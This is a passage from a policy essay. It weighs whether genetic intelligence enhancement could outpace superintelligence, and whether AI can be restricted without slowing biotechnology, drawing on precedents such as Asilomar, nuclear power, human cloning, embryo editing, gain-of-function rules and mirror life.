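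Forecasts for AI vary just as widely. Yudkowsky and Soares mention 2028 and 2032 as years in which people might die if nobody stops the race. The same reader expected AI with general human abilities in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence one to ten years after that, which puts superintelligence between about 2032 and 2056. Benson-Tilsen sees a substantial chance that AI with general human abilities will arrive within ten years and a substantial chance that it will take many decades. The table uses 2032, 2045 and 2080 as early, middle and late dates for superintelligence, and shows how long somebody would have to delay it for enhanced researchers to finish first.

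| Method | First use | Research finished | Delay needed if AI would arrive in 2032 | Delay needed if 2045 | Delay needed if 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with today's scores | 2027 | 2063 | 31 years | 18 years | None |
| Large gains, on Benson-Tilsen's estimate | 2032–2037 | 2068–2073 | 36–41 years | 23–28 years | None |
| Large gains, after a first lightly edited generation | 2057 | 2093 | 61 years | 48 years | 13 years |

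The first row is misleadingly hopeful, because today's scores add only three or four points and would produce few extra geniuses. Enhancement by the methods that might produce many would come too late under the fast and middling forecasts, unless governments first delay AI by at least two decades. The developers' pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, which is too short to make a difference. Without a delay, enhancement could help only if superintelligence is more than 40 years away, and even then the cautious approach might be too slow.

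A ban that lasted decades would give enhancement a purpose, as Yudkowsky and Soares intend. It could also make enhancement less urgent, since researchers of ordinary intelligence would have the same decades to work on alignment. Enhancement is then valuable if the problem is too hard for them, or if it shortens how long the ban has to last.

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that finding a solution in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. If a ban has a 1% chance each year of failing and leading to extinction, people have a 67% chance of surviving for 40 years and a 61% chance of surviving for 50, so finishing ten years sooner raises the chance of survival by about six points. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the enhanced people find a solution, the gain is about 1.3 points, close to his guess.

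With a much weaker ban, one with a 10% chance of failing each year, people would have only about a 1.5% chance of surviving even 40 years, and finishing enhancement sooner would hardly help. Enhancement therefore complements a fairly reliable ban but is a poor substitute for one.

Each percentage point of risk removed would save 80 million lives on average, so $1 billion would be a bargain. But the 1.3-point gain would disappear if enhanced adults made the ban slightly easier to evade, raising its yearly chance of failing from 1% to 1.1% for 20 years. Nobody can predict that precisely how people who do not yet exist would affect the risk. Benson-Tilsen himself says he is "not sure" that enhancement reduces existential risk, though he thinks it likely, and he wants to defend it to the public on its benefits to families. Those benefits are a safer basis for allowing enhancement. Because its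 effect on AI risk is uncertain, anyone who subsidises it has good reason to study that effect first.

### Whether enhancing adults would be faster

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. It would also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions much better, since an adult can consent, may already know the field, and has had years to show whether they are altruistic. If a method with large gains became available between 2042 and 2047, its users could finish ten years of work between 2052 and 2057, about 16 years sooner than under Benson-Tilsen's estimate for embryos. Restrictions would still have to delay superintelligence by at least 20 years if it would otherwise arrive in 2032, but by only 7 to 12 years if it would otherwise arrive in 2045.

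Those dates are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that any such method works. Benson-Tilsen discusses the candidates in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) and is sceptical of all of them.

- **Editing genes in the adult brain.** Reaching enough brain cells is only the first problem. Many of the relevant genes may do their work in childhood, so changing them later might achieve little.
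- **Connecting the brain to a computer.** It is unclear how an implant would make someone much better at solving hard problems. The need for surgery would also discourage people from using it.
- **Returning brain cells to a more youthful state.** This might restore some of a child's ability to learn, but it could damage existing memories and skills or cause mental illness.

He would like a method faster than changing embryos but does not see one that seems likely to work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he was advising, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to human enhancement projects of all kinds. That is at most 2% of the lowest sum he thinks would be needed to develop a powerful embryo method within ten years.

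## Whether one technology can be slowed without slowing others

Enhanced researchers could help with AI only if governments held AI back for decades while allowing genetic enhancement to advance. Some people doubt that governments would restrict one and not the other, because they expect warnings about AI to make voters and officials warier of new technology in general, including genetic technology.

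### The dial of progress

In 2023, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why two writers he respects, Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, had dismissed the dangers of AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He suggested that they think society has only one "dial of progress". A high setting lets people build houses, power stations and AI models without asking anybody, while a low one means they need permission for nearly everything.

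As Mowshowitz reconstructs it, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The best policy would be to welcome progress in most fields and make a narrow exception for anything that could cause extinction.
2. Public debate can't handle that distinction. People hear only that technology is good or that it is dangerous.
3. A warning about AI therefore also helps the opponents of new housing and nuclear energy.
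4. The resulting AI rules would protect established companies and obstruct everyday uses without preventing extinction.
5. Anyone who wants progress should therefore defend all of it in public, and work on extinction risks quietly with companies and officials.

Cowen came close to saying this in March 2020, though neither he nor Andreessen put it that way. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups volunteer to catch Covid in isolation to reduce the total harm. Cowen replied that governments could send only very blunt messages, so in practice Hanson's plan would amount to letting the virus spread.

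Mowshowitz thinks there is some truth in the idea that slowing one technology slows others. If all technology had to speed up or slow down together, he would speed it up as much as possible, despite the risk from AI, because people in a prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions about AI too. But he also noticed that advice on masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors gradually became more sensible during the pandemic because some people kept insisting on the details. He suggested a trade in which people who fear AI would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and enthusiasts for progress would concentrate on those fields too. Yudkowsky and Soares already do part of this by advocating other technologies.

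One reader replied that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else. The reader added that if people could only slow all technology or none, they should slow all of it, because a species that could not single out its most dangerous inventions would eventually destroy itself.

An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, draws a similar distinction between environmentalists who want society to use less energy and those who want plenty of energy from sources other than fossil fuels. The essay encourages more people to take the second attitude to AI, by pursuing cures, longer lives and space travel directly instead of building a general AI to deliver them.

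Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that holding back a valuable technology is ordinary. Her examples include fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She says the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In a later post, *We can prevent progress*, she points out that the FDA slows the whole pharmaceutical industry and that hardly anyone considers this extreme.

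These examples show that restraint is possible, though not that it is wise, and the strep A ban may have led to many deaths. Someone who thinks all technologies speed up or slow down together could cite the same examples as evidence that progress is too slow everywhere. Looking at what happened to neighbouring fields when people held one technology back helps show whether it can be slowed without slowing others.

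### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and barred a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

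The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) credits the conference with "leading to huge progress in biotechnology". The field might have advanced just as fast without a pause, but the rules clearly did not prevent progress. Genentech, founded in 1976, helped make human insulin in bacteria two years later.

The side effects fell mostly on researchers in the same field. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England to comply with the rules. Genentech's team avoided the strictest requirements by building the gene chemically. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt for several months, which affected Harvard and MIT.

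This technology was easy to pause because the researchers knew one another, many depended on the same government agency for money, and few companies had yet invested in the work.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to generate 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have generated about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor that utilities began building after 1978 produced power until 2023.

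Nielsen points out that opponents made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, even though no federal law banned new reactors. He uses this to dispute Bostrom's claim that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, arguing that the potential itself depends partly on public attitudes. Regulation was only one cause. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates hurt any project that took ten years to build.

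Computing and medicine advanced rapidly over the same decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all technologies speed up or slow down together. But in the energy industry, the slowdown in nuclear power led utilities to burn more coal, and the pollution killed people. Engineers also explored fewer reactor designs, and most new nuclear plants worldwide still use types that date from before 1970.

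One part of this history does suggest that slowing one technology can slow others. In 1970, Congress began requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and a court ruled the next year that nuclear regulators had to apply the law fully. The same law now delays wind farms, power lines and railways. Restrictions apparently spread more easily when governments impose them through a general procedure than when they write a rule for one technology. A limit on very large AI training runs would be a rule for one technology.

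The American slowdown in building reactors also did not stop France, which went on to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. That did Americans no harm, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a ban in only one country would not protect even that country's own people.

### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries later made human cloning illegal. The United States has never passed a federal law against it, although some states have. Almost 30 years after the announcement, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child.

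Some countries, including Canada and France, banned both human reproductive cloning and the cloning of human embryos as a source of stem cells for research. Animal cloning continued, and breeders now clone horses and cattle. In 2018, Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by much the same method that had produced Dolly the sheep.

Countries gave up very little by banning human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, a failure rate that hardly any parents or doctors would accept, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves or anybody else. The ban is good evidence that a taboo can last for decades in many countries at once, but not that one would survive the commercial pressures behind AI.

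### Embryo editing before and after He Jiankui

Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit called it "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children unless the method was known to be safe, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Their statement was not legally binding, but that month the United States Congress first passed the budget clause that blocks clinical trials.

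In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to avoid passing it on, so the girls gained little for the risk. The edits also did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people. Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* recounts that a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born.

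In March 2019, scientists from seven countries, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, Eric Lander and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to make babies. They suggested that it might last five years, after which each country could decide for itself under certain conditions. Governments never agreed to a global moratorium, but China and Japan later introduced criminal penalties. Nobody has credibly reported another edited baby since.

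Closely related work continued. British doctors first used base editing in a clinical trial in 2022, when they changed the immune cells of a teenager with leukaemia, and they later treated eight more children and two adults the same way. Scientists also kept editing embryos that would not be implanted. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) notes that Dieter Egli led both the 2020 research showing that CRISPR could destroy whole chromosomes and the 2026 work that avoided this damage. A ban on laboratory work would have kept him from finding either the danger or the possible remedy.

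The ban on embryo editing makes it harder for some couples to have healthy children. Ian Watts, an engineer in California, carries the variant for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, which gradually damages the nerves that control movement. After three rounds of IVF, he and his partner, Cheyenne Ziegler, had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three lacked the variant, according to TecnoAndroid. They want three or four children, and an embryo often fails to become a baby. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thinks editing would help only a tiny fraction of patients, since most can select a healthy embryo.

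The scandal still affects researchers who had no part in the experiment. NPR reports that Cathy Tie draws extra scrutiny because of her personal involvement with He Jiankui after his release, although she says he has nothing to do with Origin Genomics.

### How AI differs from these cases

In all four cases, neighbouring technologies kept advancing, so the strong version of the dial view looks wrong. Anyone who favours selective restraint still has to show that AI is similar enough to those cases. One reader of *We can prevent progress* doubts that it is, for three reasons: the danger gets little political attention and has no scientific consensus behind it, stopping superintelligence would have massive economic costs, and a ban would need fast global coordination. The reader says that no technology on Grace's list had all three problems.

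The first problem is getting smaller, because the break-ins of 2026 give legislators something concrete to discuss.

Another reader distinguished between giving up future gains and damaging the existing economy. When Americans stopped building reactors, they gave up future gains but kept the plants that already supplied their homes. A ban on superintelligence could likewise leave people with the AI they already use. The distinction will matter less as businesses come to depend on regular improvements, which is a reason to set limits early.

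Coordination is the hardest problem, and none of the four cases shows how to solve it. Americans could slow nuclear power without France's agreement, and a country that bans embryo editing need not worry that its rivals will gain a decisive advantage within a year.

Rules on AI may also slow the research that makes AI safer. One critic of Grace's post expects government paperwork to hamper safety research at least as much as everything else. A limit on training larger models would avoid some of this slowdown, since researchers could still study existing ones. But nobody could test alignment methods on more capable models while the limit lasted.

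### The open letter's use of germline editing

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". A note listed human cloning, human germline modification (genetic changes that descendants inherit, including embryo editing), gain-of-function research (which gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily) and eugenics.

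Eugenics is a poor example, because governments practised it for decades and did enormous harm before they stopped. Embryo editing is a much better one, because scientists and governments acted to restrict it before anyone had edited a child, and mostly succeeded. People who want AI restricted and enhancement left free would therefore be asking governments to abandon one of the best precedents for restraint while demanding more restraint on AI. But not all of them relied on this precedent. Yudkowsky, for example, did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little.

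If governments lifted the ban on embryo editing mainly because investors had lobbied them to, they would weaken it as a precedent for restricting AI. People could reasonably conclude that such bans last only until somebody expects to make money. AI developers would then have a good reason to wait for political attention to fade. The ban has not yet faced a hard test, since until recently editing damaged so many embryos that few reputable doctors would have wanted to use it.

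A ban that ended because scientists had met conditions set in advance might strengthen the precedent instead. Many people oppose an AI pause partly because they suspect it would never end. The halt on recombinant DNA research is useful to advocates of a pause because it ended. The American government has also shown that it can reimpose a pause. It stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014, resumed funding in 2017 with a new review process, and halted funding for dangerous experiments again in 2025.

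The conditions proposed for the two technologies are similar. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The 2015 summit had asked for evidence of safety and broad agreement in society before anyone used edited embryos. Someone who wants AI developers to meet these conditions can hardly exempt fertility companies from them, unless the much smaller scale of the harm justifies a lower standard. That difference in scale supports a lower standard of safety for embryo editing, but it is not a reason to give the public less of a say.

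How much of the precedent would survive also depends on what governments permitted. If they allowed editing only for serious diseases, as Tie proposes, they would still be restricting most of what the technology might one day do. Allowing enhancement freely would remove most of the restraint. Embryo selection in the United States does not affect the precedent, because nobody there has ever paused it.

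### Data centres and fertility clinics

A government would need quite different methods to enforce a ban on each technology.

| | Frontier AI | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| What a project needs | Many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity | A fertility laboratory, a skilled embryologist and a gene editor |
| Suppliers that a government could control | A few | Many |
| What an inspector could check | Chip sales, buildings and power use | Clinic records, or the DNA of the child and both parents |
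| How easily a project can move abroad | Slowly for a data centre, but quickly for a finished model | As easily as the parents can travel |
| When a country would benefit from cheating | Perhaps within months | After about 20 years |

The best place to control AI may be the factory equipment that prints the finest patterns on chips. Nielsen notes that one Dutch company, ASML, has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines. In 2018 the American government pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that the machines are surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it. But such a monopoly gives other countries a strong reason to build their own machines, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

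Embryo editing has no such bottleneck, and doctors have already avoided American law by going abroad. In 2016, John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation, which the American budget clause also blocks. A clinic in Mexico had implanted the embryo. Charo fears similar "genome-editing tourism" for embryo editing.

However, a company that wants many customers cannot easily hide, because it has to advertise. Its doctors could also lose their licences. He Jiankui's experiment became public because he wanted credit for it. A ban would probably keep embryo editing rare, even if it could not stop a few wealthy couples. Selecting embryos for intelligence would be harder to police, because a couple could take their embryos' DNA data to a company abroad and give the clinic some other reason for their choice.

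The incentives to evade a ban are much stronger for AI than for genetic enhancement. Preventive has raised less in total than a developer spends on training one frontier model. Armed forces also want AI now for intelligence work and weapons, whereas a government that edited embryos to get better soldiers would have to wait for the children to grow up. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and no worldwide agreement forbids it.

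A ban on a technology can fail when the military incentive is strong and nobody inspects. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. Data centres are easier to find than weapons laboratories, but a treaty on AI would still need inspectors whom rival governments were willing to admit.

Public criticism is easier to organise than a treaty, but it mostly affects companies that care about their reputations. Grace reports the objection that such criticism would slow the most careful AI developers and let reckless ones take the lead. Embryo editing has the same problem, since a company that publishes its plans attracts critics, while an offshore clinic can keep its plans secret.

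### What an imperfect ban can do

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans that people can evade. He compares such bans to house locks, which are well worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

A ban's benefit is clearest for embryo editing, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of edited children. A ban that prevents nine out of ten unsafe procedures prevents about nine tenths of the injuries.

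With superintelligence, one violation might be enough to kill everybody. Even so, fewer attempts would mean more time. Imagine ten secret or open projects, each with a 10% chance per year of building a dangerous system. There is an even chance that one of them will succeed within about eight months. If a ban stops nine of the ten, it takes about six and a half years for the chance to reach 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

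The ban in this example is far from fully effective, but it makes the expected wait ten times as long. That would be valuable if existing researchers could solve alignment in five years, but a ban meant to last until enhanced children could help would have to be much more effective.

### What the public would support

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about gene editing and AI in the same survey. Pew found that 30% thought widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be good for society, 30% thought it would be bad, and 39% were unsure. It also found that 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 18% were more excited than concerned. By June 2025, the share more concerned about AI had risen to 50%, and the share more excited had fallen to 10%.

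In another American poll in 2025, about two in three adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The condition makes it easy to agree, since few people would want an uncontrollable machine. The poll came out with the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which the policy analyst Dean Ball criticised for not explaining how a moratorium would work. Voters might feel differently about a particular ban once they knew what they would have to give up and which other countries had refused to join.

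Attitudes to embryo editing may be softening. TecnoAndroid reports that a European survey published in July 2026 found more supporters than opponents. But most people have distinguished between treatment and enhancement. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans said changing a baby's genes was appropriate to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% said it was appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. The survey took place a few months before He Jiankui announced his embryo-editing experiment, so opinion may have changed since.

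The same public can welcome one use of gene editing and reject another, so these answers don't fit on a single scale from opposing technology to supporting it. A politician who followed the polls would restrict superintelligence and allow some editing to prevent disease, but would go against the proposal by forbidding parents to edit for intelligence.

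## Which kinds of biotechnology meet the test applied to AI

Pew's respondents judged particular uses of gene editing rather than biotechnology as a whole, and the case against superintelligence is likewise about one kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares treat superintelligence as an exception because it could severely harm people who never accepted the risk, on a scale that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. Anyone who accepts this test also has to support restricting any kind of biotechnology that could do the same.

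Bostrom already divided biotechnology by its effects in 2002, when he proposed delaying biological weapons and speeding up defences such as vaccines and diagnostic tests. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom considered work neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, though it might still help against natural epidemics. But he thought such work was an advantage if countries "we identify as responsible" did it. That exception is doubtful, because every government thinks it is responsible, and a germ that escapes from a careful country's laboratory is just as infectious.

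### Enhancement, vaccines and diagnostics

Genetic enhancement does not meet the test. A botched edit harms a child and perhaps some descendants, and other clinics can stop using the method. Enhanced people might endanger everyone by speeding up AI, but so might well-educated people, and few people would restrict schools for that reason.

Vaccines occasionally harm people who never took them. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Some of the victims had caught the virus from a vaccinated child. Officials withdrew the vaccine within weeks and tightened the safety tests. Diagnostic tests are safer still, since a wrong result can harm a patient but cannot spread from person to person.

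Some researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that would spread from animal to animal. These come closer to meeting the test, because nobody could easily recall such a vaccine if it changed as it spread. Vaccines can also help an aggressor. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected local people with smallpox, relying on their own greater immunity. He still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, which seems right.

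### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Supporters of such research say it shows which strains to watch for and helps prepare vaccines. Critics reply that an accident could cause a pandemic.

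Biological research may already have caused a pandemic. In 1977, a strain of flu that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world, killing about 700,000 people by one estimate. The strain had barely changed in two decades, so many scientists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If a vaccine trial was responsible, even defensive work can cause a pandemic.

Pathogen research clearly meets the first part of the test, because the victims of a pandemic have not agreed to the risk. It usually does not meet the second part because a pandemic, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can develop vaccines and change the rules. A pathogen that spread easily and killed nearly everyone it infected might meet both parts, but most experiments involve nothing close to that.

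The research does not have to threaten extinction to deserve strict rules. Covid killed perhaps 20 million people. If a research programme had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that bad, it would cost 200,000 lives on average. That is only a four-hundredth of the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of human extinction, but the programme would still have to save more than 200,000 lives to be worthwhile. (The 1% is invented.)

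### American rules on pathogens and synthetic DNA

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for what his administration calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Over the next two months, the National Institutes of Health began ending or suspending projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices it used to do so. A permanent policy followed in July 2026. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says it replaces the previous rules on research that could be misused and on enhanced pathogens.

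The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets these main rules:

- **Dangerous research.** Federal money may not pay for work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven include helping it spread, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct agent.
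- **Borderline research.** If a project might have such a result, an independent body reviews it first, normally within 90 days.
- **Surprises.** Researchers whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension of borderline work continues until they do and the new reviews are in place.

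Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts say the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Confusion could add to that problem, because a university that cannot tell which experiments are forbidden may drop some useful ones to be safe, even though the policy allows the development of essential vaccines and drugs.

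The policy also leaves a large gap because it only "strongly encourages" institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight. The government acknowledges in a note that stopping all such research would require a new law. Private laboratories must still follow the rules on handling the most dangerous pathogens and the criminal ban on biological weapons. But American law is stricter about a private company's edited embryo, which could harm one family, than about some private experiments that could start a pandemic.

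The rules on synthetic DNA are also incomplete. Many laboratories order DNA from companies, which can check whether an order looks dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. A 2024 federal framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that make these checks. Trump's 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline.

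In June 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined other executives and scientists in asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes their warning that AI may erode "the knowledge barriers" that have kept attackers from getting biological weapons. Mandatory screening would help even if AI never eroded those barriers, and it would place little burden on honest researchers.

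### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that nobody could for at least a decade.

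They urged that nobody should ever try, unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe. The group of 38 included two Nobel laureates and some scientists who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most had started out sceptical of the danger. They gave five main reasons:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. They might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.
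2. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have trouble attacking it, so it might spread through many ecosystems.
3. Containment would not be secure. Laboratories have accidents, and somebody could deliberately remove any safeguards built into the bacterium.
4. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could treat the whole natural world.
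5. The benefits would be small, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues reply that many environments contain enough nutrients with no handedness. They admit that their analysis is uncertain, and nobody could settle the question completely without creating the organism. Superintelligence presents the same difficulty, since creating it to find out whether it is dangerous might cause a disaster.

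Mirror bacteria are much easier to give up than advanced AI. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a ban on mirror bacteria caused 1,000 deaths a year by delaying a few drugs, and a ban on advanced AI caused 6 million. Over a century, the ban on mirror bacteria would cause 100,000 deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by just one part in 80,000. The ban on AI would have to lower that risk by 7.5 percentage points over the same period. Someone could therefore doubt most of the biology and still sensibly support a ban on mirror bacteria.

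### What scientists and governments have agreed on mirror life

Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They did not think a voluntary halt was enough, because it would not stop someone who wants to do harm.

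Governments and international bodies have moved more slowly. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and recommended a global forum to agree on limits. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot fund it. But there is still no binding global ban, and many of the rules do not cover private funding, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

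Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to pursue laws and treaties at the same time because both take years. They regard medical countermeasures as a limited fallback. RAND's summary of their work (2026), published under the same title, describes the aim as preventing the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere".

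Scientists still disagree about how early to restrict work that could lead to a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues would stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would not add restrictions to research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. More than 20 approved medicines, including one for dialysis patients, already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. In their Straits Times article, organisers of a September 2026 meeting on the subject in Singapore suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a living mirror cell.

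The time left to make rules for mirror life may be shrinking. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living components, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Amodei has argued that a powerful enough AI could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. If so, slowing AI would also give governments more time to deal with mirror life.

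The agreement among scientists about mirror life shows that researchers can give up an ambition before anyone has been hurt, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers would do the same. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a terrible idea. There is no such agreement about superintelligence, and no company has invested billions of dollars in mirror bacteria, as companies have in AI.

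### What "singling out AI" leaves out

The table applies the test to all four branches of biotechnology and to superintelligence.

| Activity | Who bears the risk | Whether people could correct the worst mistake | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing embryos | The child, and with editing any descendants | Largely, by abandoning the method and treating the child | No |
| Making vaccines and diagnostics | Mostly patients | Usually, by withdrawing the product | No, except perhaps vaccines that spread by themselves |
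| Making pathogens more dangerous | Everyone | Usually, but perhaps only after millions of deaths | Only in the worst cases |
| Creating mirror bacteria | Everyone, and many other species | Probably not | Yes, if Adamala and colleagues are right |
| Building superintelligence | Everyone | No, if it escapes human control | Yes, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right |

The test therefore justifies restricting particular activities, not whole fields. It gives a strong reason to forbid mirror bacteria but none to restrict a chess program. Someone who applies it consistently cannot leave all biotechnology free or call superintelligence the only exception.

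The phrase "singling out AI" is misleading because the test covers only the most dangerous AI systems, and because some biotechnology gets the same treatment. Scientists who have no objection to biotechnology in general want to forbid the creation of mirror life unless new evidence shows that it would be safe.

This makes the proposal easier to defend against the charge of inconsistency. A biologist who develops drugs from mirror molecules and opposes mirror bacteria is not against biology. Supporters of restricting superintelligence can likewise say they are not against AI, if they can draw the line as clearly. Drawing it is harder for AI, because a mirror bacterium differs in kind from a mirror molecule, while nobody knows exactly when a more capable AI model becomes dangerous.

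### Whether an AI halt could spare biology

A halt on advanced AI might also slow biotechnology. NPR reports that Origin Genomics, for example, is using cells that carry disease mutations to test gene editors designed with the help of AI. Other AI models predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones. Two developers of AlphaFold, the best known of these models, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

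In 2023, Yudkowsky suggested that if he could write the law himself, he would exempt AI that worked only on biology and did not learn from internet text, as long as it did not begin to talk or plan. He wanted to leave room for work on human intelligence enhancement. The exemption makes sense if the danger is an AI that pursues its own goals, since a program that only predicts protein shapes contains no information about how to persuade people or escape from a data centre.

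A halt based on computing power would spare most AI models trained on biological data without an exemption. Training ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations, and training Evo 2, which models DNA, took about twice that. Both are well below 10²⁵, the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. However, the most useful future models may be trained on both DNA and the text of scientific papers. A company might also start with an exempt model and gradually train it on all other kinds of data.

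A biology model could still help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its threshold for other models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Yudkowsky was worried about losing control of the AI, whereas Biden's rule was mostly about people misusing it. A law that addressed only loss of control would exempt models that might deserve scrutiny because people could misuse them.

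The American policy of July 2026 allows purely computational research, even when a program designs a novel biological agent, unless a foreign institution or person of concern takes part. Once a researcher plans to make the agent, the ordinary rules on dangerous research apply. This protects useful software but leaves designs uncontrolled until somebody tries to use them. The White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor how AI and biology are combining.

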